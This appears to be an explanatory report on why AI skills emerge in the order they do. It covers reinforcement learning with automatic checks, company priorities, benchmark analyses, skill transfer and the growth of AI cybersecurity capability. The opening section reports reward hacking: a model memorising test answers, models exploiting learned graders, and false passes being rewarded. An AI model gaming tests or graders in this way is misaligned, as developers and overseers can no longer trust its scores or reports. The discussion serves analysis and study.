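Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, even if the score is mistaken. In the hotel example, a version that recognizes the test calendars and returns stored answers would score 1 without being able to find a double booking in any other calendar. Training would then make this trick, which researchers call *reward hacking*, more common.

A faulty check does more harm on harder tasks. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts. If the model truly succeeds half the time, about 95% of the attempts that training rewards are real successes. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, only about 2% are, so the model would mostly learn to produce failures that pass the test. False passes are a serious concern even in programming, where METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a project's tests. Cognition used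 earlier versions of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its checks and repeatedly tightened the checks.

Penalizing good work also harms training. In the *DAPO* experiments, the standard method penalized any answer that ran past the length limit, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. When the team left those answers out of the training signal, the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%.

Rules are harder to game than learned graders, which are models trained to predict how people would rate an answer. DeepSeek did not use learned graders for mathematics and programming because its models found ways to exploit them in long training runs. It later used them to improve general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model trained purely on rules was strong at mathematics and code but limited at writing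 and open-ended questions. This is some of the most direct evidence for the checkability explanation, because a single training run strengthened the skills that its rules could score while others lagged. The evidence is confounded, however, because the training problems also came from the fields that improved.

Delay is a separate obstacle. Each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen roughly in order. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps would take about 28 years if scores took a day to arrive, and 2,600 years if they took three months, like a company's quarterly results. Testing more companies in parallel would make each step more informative but wouldn't shorten the wait. A developer could use a quicker substitute, such as a simulated market, but the model would then learn to succeed in the simulation rather than in the real market.

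### Creating abilities or bringing them out

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a pretrained model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, and training then lets it succeed on the first attempt, the training has arguably made an existing ability more reliable.

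*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

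Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

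A model could guess a correct AIME answer by luck, since the answer is just a number. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest questions it had answered correctly in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one solution had valid reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller model. Training fixed 29 GSM8K problems that the model had got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but even before this training, it could solve all 29 within 64 random attempts.

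Training may change only a few of a model's choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a pretrained model solve 120 AIME problems, but replaced its choice of next token with the trained version's whenever the two differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, which had raised accuracy from 10% to 19%. Just making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

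*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even stronger effect, with the first two tokens, once fixed, bringing a pretrained model close to its trained version. Zhang and colleagues found no extra benefit from a second token on their harder problems, and inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the rest of the gain. So the opening can put a model into a useful mode, but much of the benefit comes from good decisions later in the solution.

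The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new strategies comes from an artificial puzzle. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in two steps. The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. Its pretraining had included only single steps, but going one step at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

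On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then began to combine them and reuse the combinations. A second copy, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stalled. It had copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in those attempts, while the model trained with GRPO also learned from failed attempts that used the same shortcuts.

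Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits, and got a similar result. At four levels of difficulty, with 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine cases, the trained model also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that its training had never required.

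These findings conflict less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new skills by making a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve. In the ten-step example above, improving each step from 50% to 74% raises success on the whole task from 0.1% to 5%. The untrained model would have a 94% chance of failing all 64 attempts, which would make it appear to lack the ability. Whether a fifty-fold improvement counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Yue and colleagues concede that even choosing words at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

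The order in which capabilities emerge depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve models in a given field. If it only brought out abilities from pretraining, checkable fields would improve quickly and then level off near the limit of those abilities. If it can keep building on its own results, checkable fields could continue to pull ahead of others. Most of the evidence for a limit comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and from fairly short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The mathematical results of late 2026 also make an early limit hard to believe, although they do not show how much the pretrained models could have done alone.

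Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained reductions that followed one another in sequence. When the data had the same number of reductions but fewer in a row, the model found far fewer shortcuts. Public code and worked mathematics are full of such sequences. The model also needed easier problems to start on, and it could solve 60% of its training problems one step at a time. For most kinds of work, somebody would have to build and pay for a supply of problems graded by difficulty, each with a reliable check.

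## Where AI companies direct their money and effort

AI companies pay for most of the practice problems their models train on, so their priorities help determine which skills improve. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka (2025) argues that every serious contender's top priority is automating AI research, because success there would speed up work on everything else.

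Suppose a company wants to automate both AI research and bookkeeping. Each would take its staff a year, but automated research would double the speed of any later project. The company would finish both in 18 months if it started with research, compared with 24 if it started with bookkeeping. But starting with research means bookkeepers would see no change for the first year, then very rapid change over the next six months.

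Paleka therefore expected AI to improve steadily at the daily work of AI researchers, above all programming, because companies are always working on it and quickly make any easy improvements. He predicted a year or two in which public models would be much worse at work unrelated to AI research than they could be with deliberate training, because the most talented staff would be working on other things.

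Paleka divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, progress was deliberate, with developers either training a system on data for one task or writing the code for it themselves. Between 2019 and 2023, progress was largely unintended, as training on broad internet text improved many skills that developers had not targeted. Since then it has been deliberate again, with developers choosing their data carefully and building training environments, each of which combines a task, the tools to attempt it, and automatic scoring. Paleka thinks a fourth phase is likely, in which reinforcement learning starts to improve skills that developers did not train. He expects fewer unplanned gains than in the second phase, because the remaining skills are more specialized and have less in common.

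Paleka accepts that companies will also work on other skills to earn money or to attract staff and investors. This exception covers much of what any company does, so almost any pattern of spending could be made to fit the argument.

### Stated goals

Both leading American developers have made automated AI research an explicit goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

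Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies must submit before selling shares to the public, on October 26. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

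OpenAI's researchers already use coding agents heavily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The daily amount was a little over $600 in mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in two months, which matches Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. List prices probably overstate what the usage costs OpenAI, and some of the increase came from switching to more expensive models.

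Paleka's argument also requires that better research tools speed up AI development, and there is some evidence that they do. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

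Companies also move staff for reasons largely unrelated to speed or sales. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers' work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

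### What programming earns

Programming also brings in revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew from $87 million in January 2024 to $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion that May. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the run-rate revenue of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. Claude Code therefore brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue that February. Programming's total share must have been larger, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their coding tools.

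Anthropic's position is strongest in coding. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers, which put Anthropic's share at 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of spending on coding. Menlo Ventures, the investment firm that ran the survey, owns part of Anthropic and so has an interest in the result. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) also uses the 54% figure, and argues that Claude Code protects Anthropic from competitors more than a lead on any benchmark does. If so, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep improving Claude's programming even without Paleka's argument.

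Customers in fields other than programming may pay just as well. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the most capable models bring a high return, including law, finance and chip design as well as software engineering and AI self-improvement. If revenue alone determined the order in which capabilities emerge, skills in law, finance and chip design should have arrived at about the same time as programming.

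### What it costs to train models for other jobs

AI companies have begun to pay for such skills. Mercor, one of their largest suppliers, recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to assess models' answers. The Information obtained a financial document showing that Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models, as relayed in *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026). Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts, or around $400 million in those six months.

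In November, Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Announcing the deal in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, wrote that AI labs want models that do "economically valuable work". Labs pay lawyers $400 an hour to train models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

At that rate, practice material for legal work is expensive. Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task in the FrontierCode benchmark. If a lawyer spent 40 hours creating a good legal task, it would cost $16,000. A set of 17,000 tasks, matching the number of mathematics problems in the *DAPO* recipe, would cost $272 million. *DAPO*'s problems needed much less work because they already had answers. Large AI companies could afford the legal set, but they would need to expect a return.

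Mercor's revenue covers all fields, so it does not show how much more companies spent on programming than on law. Figures for training environments are even harder to find. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, but that total includes other services as well as training environments.

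Paleka predicted that AI companies would neglect unrelated skills for a year or two, except where those skills earned money. The money going to lawyers and doctors is some evidence against this prediction, but it could also fall under his exception or mean that the period of neglect is ending.

### Directed technical change

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu modeled how companies in general choose which technologies to improve. In his theory, an improvement is worth more if it has a larger market or helps produce something more expensive. Companies also consider how easily research in each field yields results, which may depend on the field's past progress.

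A simplified version shows how these forces combine. Let e be the effort a company puts into a field, η (eta) how easy progress is there, and M the value of each unit of progress to the company. Suppose also that effort has diminishing returns, so that doubling progress takes four times the effort:

progress in field i = ηᵢ · √eᵢ

The company earns the most when a little more effort would bring in the same amount in every field. If it did not, the company could gain by moving staff from one field to another. This condition gives:

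eᵢ ∝ (Mᵢ · ηᵢ)²

Suppose progress in programming is worth twice as much as progress in bookkeeping and is three times as easy. The product of M and η is then six times as large for programming, so the company puts 36 times as much effort into it. Progress grows with the square root of effort, so the extra effort makes programming advance six times as fast. Because programming is also three times as easy, it advances 18 times as fast overall. With equal effort, it would advance only three times as fast.

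Ease matters more than market size here because it makes each hour of work more productive and also attracts more hours. If both fields were equally valuable, programming would still advance nine times as fast, and its larger market only doubles that ratio. The exact ratios depend on the assumed square root, but ease has both effects under any similar rule of diminishing returns.

The same formula can explain why companies work on mathematics, which has few paying customers. If progress in mathematics were worth a tenth as much as progress in bookkeeping but were ten times as easy, the two fields would get equal effort and mathematics would advance ten times as fast. Progress in mathematics also has value beyond sales, because a famous proof can attract investors and staff, and companies may hope that practice in mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning. Paleka's argument also fits the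 formula, because the value of progress in AI research includes the time it saves in every other field.

Companies can redirect some resources quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted about 85% of that computing power to other models. This shift was between models rather than fields, but it suggests that computing power seldom sits idle for long when one use becomes unavailable.

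### How company priorities show up in test scores

If priorities matter, models from companies with different priorities should have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such differences with principal component analysis, a statistical method that combines many measurements into a few weighted sums. The first sum captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later sum captures as much as possible of what is left.

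The first component explained about half the variation and amounted to general ability, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The second had positive weights on some benchmarks and negative weights on others.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Jobs in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop computer use | 0.37 |
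| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at long tasks with tools, and worse at mathematics and vision, than expected from its general ability. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents.

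The component is only borderline significant, barely larger than would be expected from random data. Many models were also missing scores on some tests, and Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This could exaggerate the resemblance between models from the same company.

A second method gives each model separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model whose general score is 160 (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). With this method, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that most generations of Claude scored above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored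 within one point of their general level. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile, scoring six points higher in mathematics than in software engineering.

These differences are small. On Epoch AI's general scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, so the best models gained about 20 points in 14 months. At that pace, Astra's six-point gap equals about four months of progress, and the three points by which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat Astra on software engineering equal about two. In 2025, by contrast, computer use was roughly two years behind software, if we convert METR's ratio of time horizons into time.

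### Why field-specific scores cannot compare progress between fields

Epoch AI warns against comparing how fast the mathematics and software scores rose over several years, because its method makes every field's score rise at about the same overall pace as the general index.

The reason is the formula behind the index, σ(α · (C − D)), where C is a model's capability, and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI first fits this formula to all the benchmarks together, then keeps D and α fixed and recalculates C for each model from the benchmarks in one field.

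Suppose that general capability rises from 130 to 150, while scores rise from 10% to 90% on a mathematics benchmark and from 40% to 60% on a bookkeeping one. The first step has to attribute both changes to the same 20-point rise in capability, so it fits a steep slope of 0.22 for mathematics and a shallow slope of 0.04 for bookkeeping. The second step uses these slopes to convert the scores back into capability. Both fields then appear to rise from 130 to 150, although the mathematics score rose far more.

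The scores can still show that one company's models are unusually good at something, or that a model improved suddenly in one field. But because they only compare models with each other, they can't reveal a preference that all companies share equally. If every company favored programming to the same degree, no model would stand out. Paleka's claim is about such a shared preference, so the scores can support the general idea that priorities matter, but they can't show how much priorities matter across the industry.

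### Whether money sets the order or follows it

Effort improves the skills it targets. For example, Cognition made an already well-trained model better at coding with an extra round of reinforcement learning. But this does not explain why companies chose to work on programming. Customers bought Claude Code because Claude could already write useful code, and the resulting revenue justified further work on it. If abundant public code and automatic tests had already made it easy to improve models at programming, investment widened an existing lead.

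Comparing companies at the same date helps separate the effect of their priorities from that of the data and automatic checks available to all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI could both use public code and mathematics and check answers automatically, so differences between their models are more likely to come from choices about data, staff and training. Those differences amount to months, much less than the gaps of years between some fields. Either company priorities explain little of the order in which capabilities emerge, or most of their effect comes from priorities the companies share.

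Two cases suggest that effort alone is not enough for fast progress. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were relatively strong at desktop work, according to Epoch AI's second component, yet METR found far shorter time horizons for computer use than for software. Self-driving companies have spent heavily for more than a decade but progressed slowly.

Mathematics is a difficult case for a different reason. For several generations Claude scored below its general level on mathematics tests, yet Williams reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Anthropic may have put more effort into mathematics, which would fit the narrowing gap in Epoch AI's scores. General progress may also have improved Claude's mathematics.

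Market size alone does not explain the order in which capabilities emerge either. Computer and mathematical jobs are a small share of US employment, and most management and legal work also happens on computers. Programming is a better early market than its size suggests because programmers can easily catch an unreliable assistant's mistakes.

### Uneven results within AI research

OpenAI's data suggest that effort alone doesn't determine success, because agents do much better at some parts of AI researchers' work than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed tasks from researchers without human help between August 1 and October 18. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means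 running finished models for users.

Agents' odds of success were about 11 times higher for monitoring than for serving code, and task length might explain some of the difference. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so doubling the length divided the odds of success by about 1.6. At that rate, length alone would explain the gap only if serving tasks took people about 39 times as long as monitoring tasks. With METR's steeper slope of 0.6, which divides the odds by about 1.8 per doubling, they would still have to take about 16 times as long. A difference that large is possible if monitoring means a quick look at a chart, but some of the gap probably comes from the nature of the work.

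A lack of incentive is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI pays for computing power every time someone uses ChatGPT, so better serving code would save it money. Programs can also measure how fast such code runs. But serving code has to handle many simultaneous requests on specialized hardware, and some faults may appear only under heavy load. The most advanced examples are also probably private, so models have less to learn from than in ordinary programming. Monitoring mostly requires an agent to notice a problem, which is often easier than fixing it. *How OpenAI’s Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (2026) similarly describes agents that find the cause of a slowdown in ChatGPT, but calls fixing it "the hard part".

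Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they give agents only routine monitoring tasks but the hardest serving problems, the figures exaggerate the difference in skill between the two kinds of work. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so some of the increase may come from better choices of task as well as better models.

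Agents also do very little high-level planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using six phases of research work: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Between January and August, output grew in every category, especially technical help and monitoring, but planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. That small share reflects how researchers use agents more than what agents can do, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program and people still set OpenAI's priorities.

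Such unevenness limits how much automation can speed up research overall. Suppose serving code takes ten hours of a team's 40-hour week, and agents do everything else instantly. The team still needs ten hours to do a week's work, so it works at most four times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, which gives the company a strong reason to automate those tasks next. Paleka's steady average for AI research could therefore consist of many separate skills that improve at different times.

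The division of labor between people and AI agents is already changing. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

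## How skills carry over: the case of cybersecurity

Whether companies have to train every skill separately depends on how much skills transfer between tasks. If transfer is strong, a capability can emerge early because it resembles something companies already work on. Otherwise, it emerges only after somebody pays for its own data and training environments. Finding flaws in software is a useful test case. It resembles ordinary programming, AI became good at it early, and observers disagree about whether the company with the strongest model trained for it directly.

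### The general factor

Epoch AI measured how consistently models rank across different tests by comparing pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. So a mathematics test is nearly as good a guide to how models will rank on a coding test as another coding test is.

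People show the same pattern. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and he proposed that a single underlying ability explains this. The *general factor* is the statistical counterpart of that ability, the dimension that accounts for more of the differences in scores than any other. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that it accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.

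That figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. The general factor explained only about half the variation in Epoch AI's comparison of companies' models, probably because Epoch AI's benchmarks were much more varied than Krakauer's five tests, which are all made up of short written problems.

### How comparing old and new models inflates the correlation

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose a researcher tests three models from 2023 and three from 2026 on mathematics and bookkeeping. Within each group of three, the best model at mathematics is the worst at bookkeeping, so the two skills are perfectly opposed. But every 2026 model beats every 2023 model at both. From worst to best, the ranks are then 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in mathematics and 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4 in bookkeeping. The rank correlation is:

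ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × 35) = 0.54

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five generations of three models each, the correlation would be 0.93, even though within every generation the models' order on one skill is still the exact reverse of their order on the other.

Epoch AI warns that its own figures have this problem. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 can produce a more distinctive ranking.

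Krakauer removed much of this effect by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time. He then checked whether a model that beat the line on one benchmark also tended to beat it on the others. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing the effect of release date lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and the general factor's share of the variation from 90% to 77%.

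Most of the general factor remained, and some pairs of skills were more closely linked than others. The correlation was 0.90 between school arithmetic problems and short programming exercises, but only 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. These numbers come from 19 models. Models released in the same month also differ in size and budget, and a bigger model tends to be better at everything, whether or not one skill helped another.

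The general factor may also be getting weaker. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could explain the drop if it improved those skills much more than others. But four models are far too few to establish a decline, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

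### Transfer or training on everything at once

Even a correlation free of time trends would not prove transfer. Suppose that a company adds a thousand law tasks and a thousand chemistry tasks to its training before each release, and that practice in one subject never helps with the other. Its scores in law and chemistry would still rise together. A richer company that added twice as many of both would score higher in both. Krakauer similarly notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks.

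To separate these possibilities, a researcher could train one copy of a model on mathematics, give an identical copy the same amount of some other training, and test both in a third field that neither has practiced. *Logic Before Language* used a design close to this one. Training on formal derivations improved other skills, while training on another kind of symbolic data did not, so transfer depends on what the model practices.

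Skills learned through reinforcement learning seem to transfer well to similar tasks. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model to simplify logical circuits, and it correctly applied kinds of shortcut that its training had never required. Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, writes that practice on puzzles provides "surprisingly strong transfer" to olympiad mathematics, although he gives no figures. Transfer to less similar tasks seems weaker. For example, DeepSeek's model trained with rule-based rewards had limited writing ability.

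Commercial models provide a rougher comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists scores for GPT-5.2 and its coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex. The coding version scored 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points higher on two tests of programming and command-line work, but no higher on cybersecurity contests (67.4%, compared with 67.7%). The coding gains were so small that little improvement could have carried over to cybersecurity.

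If transfer is strongest between similar skills, programming should transfer to cybersecurity better than to most other fields. Finding a security flaw, like fixing an ordinary bug, requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might go wrong, running the program and revising the guess. Strong transfer from programming to security would therefore be only weak evidence that programming also helps with law or management.

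### How fast cybersecurity skills have grown

Several groups have applied METR's time-horizon method to cybersecurity. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and tested ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% time horizon grew about 360-fold, from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

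The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every 8 months, then revised this in February 2026 to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI also calculated from METR's data that software horizons doubled every 4.2 months over the same period.

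| Estimate | Field | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cybersecurity | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cybersecurity | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

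The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months is too small to mean much. Leaving out any single model moves AISI's cybersecurity estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is probably too narrow, since AISI's estimate three months earlier was 8 months. New models or a different choice of period can evidently change the trend far more than removing one model does.

The levels are even harder to compare than the rates. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, four times as long as on Lyptus's security tasks. But Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is as large as ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured, so the apparent gap between security and software might come mostly from the token limit.

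An earlier estimate shows how much such choices matter. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that found a doubling time of about five months but a horizon of only six minutes for the best models. If both estimates of the horizon were right, it would have grown from six minutes to three hours in about eight months, doubling every seven weeks, which is faster than anyone measured. Most of the difference probably comes from the methods, since the June study used single-shot evaluations and five existing benchmarks.

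AISI's horizons also have limits. Its tasks are self-contained. It timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

In spring 2026, two models performed well above the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the cap. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

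Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a different measure, an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos 5, which followed in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests.

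### Two explanations for Mythos Preview's skills

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill in cybersecurity. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Since nobody knew about these flaws, the model cannot have memorized them from its training text.

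The change was even larger in *exploit development*, which means showing that a known flaw can be abused. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had since repaired. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills to transfer. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write. They say the skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

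Millidge suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks, though he calls his argument highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He argues that such tasks suit reinforcement learning because there is a huge variety of public software to practice on and attempts are easy to score. Anthropic had already built the tools for training coding agents, and it regularly tested its models' security skills for safety reasons, so it could have turned those tests into training environments with little extra work.

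He then points to the uneven gains, which he saw as huge in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. He thinks a larger pretraining run improves everything modestly, while a sharp gain in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

Both accounts involve transfer. Millidge thinks the model's programming skills let it overcome the exploration problem in reinforcement learning. He and Anthropic disagree about whether those skills were enough by themselves. If they were, more capabilities could emerge without anyone planning them. If not, the order in which capabilities emerge depends more on which training environments companies build.

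Anthropic's report supports Millidge's premise about scoring. Programs can detect the kinds of memory error that Carlini and colleagues mostly searched for, and all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real. Anthropic also regularly runs its models on roughly a thousand public projects, with about 7,000 starting points, and grades the worst failure they cause on a five-step scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten projects. These projects would make an excellent training environment, but Anthropic could no longer use them to measure its models if it trained on them, which gives it a reason to keep at least this set out of training.

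### Were the gains really uneven?

In published scores, the gains look less concentrated in security than Millidge suggests. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. The security figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the command-line figures from Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, and the software repair and mathematics figures from Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*. The last column shows how much the odds of success rose, because the same gain in percentage points means something different near the top of a scale than lower down.

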